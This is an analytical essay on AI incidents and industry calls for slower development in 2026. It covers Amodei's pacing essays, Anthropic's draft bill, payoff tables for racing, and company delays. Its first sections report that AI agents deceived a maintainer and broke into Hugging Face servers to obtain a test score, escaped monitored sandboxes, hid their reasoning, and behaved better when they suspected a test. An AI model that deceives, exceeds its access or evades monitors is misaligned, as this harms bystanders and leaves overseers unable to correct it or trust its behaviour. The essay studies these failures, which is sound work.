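In early July, OpenAI found and removed part of the problem, but the agents built a replacement by another route. OpenAI had also helped create the danger by training unusually persistent agents and giving them impossible tasks. This differs from a minefield, where the mines are already buried and stay in place, so a runner who finds one can go around it.

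The danger wasn't well hidden. The agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain words, and the records were on OpenAI's own systems for weeks, but mostly nobody was looking at them. Failing to check available records is an easier problem than Karnofsky's King Lear problem, in which a model behaves well whenever it could be caught.

These events also hurt bystanders more than the companies in the race. Hugging Face does not compete to build the most powerful models, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no part in the race. The damage was limited partly because of luck. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and most stopped because something ended their runs, not because anyone had discovered the attack.

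The danger of moving too fast is one part of the comparison that holds up well. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI restarted its tests three days after a serious outage, before it understood the cause. In both cases, a careful organization relied on a precaution that had been adequate for weaker models.

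The events of 2026 were more like an industrial accident, which starts with shortcuts and ignored alarms, often injures outsiders, and teaches the operator something. The minefield is still a better comparison for a powerful model that hides its aims. None of these incidents shows that such a model exists, but they do show that models will deceive people and attack real systems for something as trivial as a test score. That makes it harder to dismiss concerns about what they might do for a larger aim.

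### Whether the danger is becoming harder to see

Almost everything investigators learned about these incidents came from the models' written reasoning. In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, gave his personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad. By December he was less comfortable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

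Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute problems without visible working, while no earlier model could solve problems rated above about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they leave subjects out without being told to.

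In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

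A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims that it was in a simulation were persuasive enough to convince the monitor too.

Newer models have done much better in tests. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had suggested that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

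It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In one test, AISI found that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where signs inside the model connect its suspicion to an actual choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 43% on that measure, and the three earlier models in the comparison scored between 32% and 36%.

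Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave about 2% of the time. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real work, users will see it misbehave about 27% of the time.

Suspecting a test may also make a model bolder in hacking tasks. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had estimated neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. Until someone does, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that training has changed the model's behavior in tests, but weaker evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Karnofsky predicted this ambiguity, which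 has grown as scores have improved.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the minefield picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They expect companies and governments to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to give a system more power only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Harms would then appear gradually, and society could manage them with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. They think building this resilience is wiser than planning around a sudden catastrophe.

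Much of what happened in 2026 fits their account. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out, and a human reviewer turned down the malicious code. The causes included open connections, excessive access and missing monitors, which security engineers know how to fix. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, but this is limited reassurance because the model probably could not reach the internet in most of those runs.

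Other facts are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to accommodate. They rely on slow adoption to keep harm gradual, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that harmed the company during a test, before any customer could adopt it. The attack also moved much faster than the people responsible for stopping it. The agents controlled Hugging Face servers less than three days after the first message on the main board, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice. AISI wrote that in several of its own cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on an alert person.

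Their approach can handle such incidents as long as someone notices in time. In 2026 the agents mostly left a readable trail, yet Hugging Face still discovered the attack before OpenAI did. If models keep getting better at escaping unnoticed, the existing tools will have to improve just as quickly. AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

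## The leading companies call for a slower pace, September to December 2026

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Karnofsky had given people little reason to expect this when he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the AI race was not a coordination problem, because too many developers did not want to slow down at all. On his view, a call for a slower pace would persuade only the people who already wanted one. But if he was wrong, the companies might mainly need a way to trust one another.

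### Reluctant and eager racers

Karnofsky did not share the assumption, common among people who worry about AI, that every developer would like to go more slowly but hurries for fear of the others. He accepted that if this were true, anyone who raced would be part of the problem, much like someone who drops litter. But he said that some developers do not believe in the risks, and some might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. He compared racing against such people to fighting tigers that are trying to kill you, which nobody would call a failure to cooperate.

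Two small tables show why the difference matters. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to Company A and then to Company B, and the numbers are invented. Here both companies are reluctant racers:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to slow down, with a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it, would solve the problem, and both companies would want to sign it.

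Now suppose B is an eager racer, because it doubts the danger or expects to win. A's numbers stay the same:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

B now prefers a race between the two companies to a joint slowdown, so it has no reason to sign. Only a penalty of more than 3 would make it slow down, and somebody with authority over B would have to impose it. Karnofsky came to a similar conclusion, telling 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reach low risk without government policy, because everyone would have to follow the same rules.

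An outsider cannot easily tell which table describes the real race, because B races in both unless someone enforces an agreement. B's public statements don't settle the question, because an eager racer gains when A slows down and so has a reason to praise slowing down. A company reveals more about its preferences when it voluntarily gives something up or supports a law that would bind it. An eager racer can also become a reluctant one if it is convinced of the danger.

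### Amodei's first essay

Employees had asked for a slower pace before their bosses did, and their July letter called for an international effort to make one possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, can build AI above a stated level of capability. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, used a car to explain how this differs from a pause. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, he wrote, while pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine. Another commenter liked the idea but did not see how anyone would measure the speed limit.

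In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace," he added, in a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after Sloan's post.

On September 12 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind about speed was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI would build better versions of itself without human help.

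His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

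Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways researchers could examine. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

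1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
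3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Only Anthropic could carry out the first step in its own offices, and it was the only step that didn't limit anyone's speed. Amodei put this step first because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check that the rival is keeping it.

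### The replies

According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of them their chips, did not. Parekh adds that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, answered that the companies were already free to slow down. That is true of each company on its own, but a reluctant racer that slows down alone gets the worst result in the table. The companies are much less free to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei had written that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Sacks still had a fair point, because any company that truly feared a catastrophe within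 a year could have acted alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI later did.

On September 29, AI companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control over advanced AI and encourages steps across the industry similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. The Accord has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty, so it leaves the payoffs in the tables almost unchanged. It may still help reluctant racers a little if outside assessors let each company see that the others are being careful.

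### China

Amodei considered agreement with China the hardest part of his plan. The United States and China took a small step that September, when Trump hosted a state visit and the White House announced an incident reporting hotline between the two countries. Amodei welcomed the hotline. It could help if a group of agents escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds, and a government that uses it has to admit an embarrassing failure.

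In his essays, he hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies alone slowed down by a year, Chinese developers could catch up or overtake them, unless much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on learning from American models.

Amodei wants to slow China down while the United States is being careful. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. But Amodei wants to deny China chips while asking it to trust an agreement, and Chinese leaders may see the controls as proof that America means to win. The AI Futures Project earlier proposed putting international coordination before serious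 domestic regulation. It now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules, which don't require China's agreement.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic soon ran into trouble over domestic rules when Politico published, on October 16, a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which also reports that companies could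 pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws.

The word "imminent" would have made the power very hard to use against misalignment, because a government that had to prove that disaster was imminent could not act in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show whether the risk is high or low.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive. Some safety advocates were "viscerally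 angry", and within four days the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put into legal language ideas the company had promoted for months. He said Amodei's thoughts on pacing were so new that the team was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants. The leak came only five weeks after the essay, which partly excuses Anthropic. But its lobbyists were asking for a narrow power to prevent a catastrophe that its chief executive was warning was possible within a year.

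### Amodei's second essay

By November 30, when Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his position on state law had moved a long way from the draft. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

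| What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing by December |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block both release and training | Allowing outside tests, without any power to block |
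| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Hosting METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| A wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | Waiting 14 days, as an experiment |
| Limits on training and deployment above certain capability levels, unless safety has kept up | Delaying its next model and some releases, on its own judgment |

Johnson (2026) names the evaluators in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. SecureBio works on biological threats, and Accenture is a consulting firm. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison describes the evaluators' access well but their authority less well, because bank supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. They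 might still notice what a company's own staff overlook, such as the agents' message boards that OpenAI failed to take seriously in May.

METR had already shown that such access could give the public an estimate of a company's progress that didn't come from the company itself. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

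Amodei considered slowing development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking new models until safeguards had caught up. He was more enthusiastic about blocking new models, because it gives companies that want to move faster an incentive to make their technology safer. He suggested that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is needed.

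This is an if-then commitment in which a government judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause in February because it did not want to stop alone, and Amodei was now asking for a law that would require everyone to stop.

### How much a waiting period slows a company

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any new model that advances the frontier. During that time the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure.

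The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the older model. If they work g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then in a wait of w days they do work that would have taken w/g days with the new model, so they lose w − w/g days. The speeds in this table are invented.

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
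|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

A company therefore gives up little by waiting when each model is a modest improvement, and much more when AI research is speeding up sharply, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. A waiting period also limits how often a model can help build its successor, to at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. New generations still take months, so neither limit matters much yet. In the meantime, the shorter wait gives safety researchers a two-week head start with each new model.

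### OpenAI's position

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

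OpenAI gave no figure for any of these limits. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished for someone who could do something about it. Still, the requirement to show safeguards first closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle, so if both companies mean it, they have the beginnings of an agreement.

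### Finding a measure

No such agreement can work until the companies can measure capability in a way they all accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text; a lower score is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the next N words in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words.

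Amodei praised OpenAI for the idea. An assessor could measure how well a model predicts secret text (its perplexity), which would make it hard for a developer to prepare. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so the measure could miss some of the most dangerous improvements.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods, rather than extra computing, had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

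The main duties in California's and New York's laws begin only above that figure, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall outside those laws unless later fine-tuning pushes them above it. Europe's lower threshold is more likely to cover them. Kaplan's figures support Amodei's preference for limits based on what a model can do, though Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

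### Whether anything slowed

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other changes at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which pushed back some launches. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads.

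OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards, and both decisions, unlike Anthropic's, followed a failure.

| Company | Leading models, autumn 2026 | What it gave up |
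|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | At least six weeks of pretraining, some launch dates, two weeks' research use of each new frontier model, and more than 100 capability staff |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Some training time in September, and the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4, by October | Apparently nothing it has announced |
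| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by November | Apparently nothing it has announced |

Releases and progress therefore continued. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI that helps build its successors. In October the company had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

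Anthropic's six-week delay affects its position in the race much more than it slows AI as a whole. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he is right about Anthropic's position, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But if the company is advancing twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if all progress stopped for those six weeks (2 × 46/52). The actual slowdown is smaller, because only pretraining is on hold.

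Anthropic's safety framework did not require any of this. Weeks before the essay, the company said it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but it had promised to hold back such a model only if it had a clear lead. Google DeepMind's remarks suggest that Anthropic could not have claimed one, so the delay went somewhat further than its written promises.

### Self-interest

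Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected to Amodei's first essay because it came from the company that was winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had just finished its second profitable quarter in a row and was preparing to go public. A general slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which would benefit the leader. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but he did not want the AI industry to police itself.

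Others doubted Anthropic because they thought it was doing too much to speed up the race. Days before its shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On November 19, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, with Coxon among the speakers, and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Mowshowitz also worried that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race, and added that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

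Amodei's proposals don't closely match the usual form of regulatory capture, in which large companies write rules that small ones can't afford to follow, because he would exempt everyone far from the frontier. A leading company would also be the first to reach any capability limit and have to stop. But tighter chip controls serve Anthropic's commercial interest by holding back Chinese competitors, and so does any rule that keeps followers from closing the gap. The October draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, looks much more like capture than the November essay does. Anthropic abandoned part of that draft's position only after the text leaked.

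Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay. One day's rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, especially since the price had fallen below its initial level the week before and there were rumors of a breakthrough in codebreaking. But if investors are relaxed about a six-week delay, Anthropic could probably delay longer without losing their support, and other companies have less excuse for not delaying at all.

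### Karnofsky's claim after the autumn

Karnofsky's claim that the coordination view "explains almost nothing" about AI risk now looks too strong. Amodei fits the table of reluctant racers well, because he accepted a delay that nobody had forced on Anthropic and asked for a law that would bind the company. He also wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which is what a reluctant racer would want from a deal. Competition law is an obstacle to such a deal, but governments could remove it.

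Altman's position is harder to interpret. OpenAI made sacrifices in September and October, but after its own models had misbehaved or failed tests, when going ahead might have hurt it more. Its proposal includes no numerical limit that could make it stop. Hassabis and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours but have apparently given nothing up since, and someone eager to race could have done the same.

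The more modest version of Karnofsky's claim, that enough developers want to race to keep the race going, still holds. Statements of agreement from four or five American executives don't bind developers in China, and one eager developer can be enough to keep reluctant ones racing. Karnofsky also predicted that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. OpenAI instead responded with a call for limits of its own, but nobody will know until 2027 whether it used Anthropic's six weeks to get ahead.

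Better evidence should start to come in January 2027, when Anthropic's delay is due to end or be extended and the company has promised to publish a policy on the pace of its development. A new Congress also takes office that month, after midterm elections in which anger at AI helped the Democrats. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to make AI regulation a top priority. The companies that praised a slower pace in September will then each have to decide whether to lobby for a law that enforces one.
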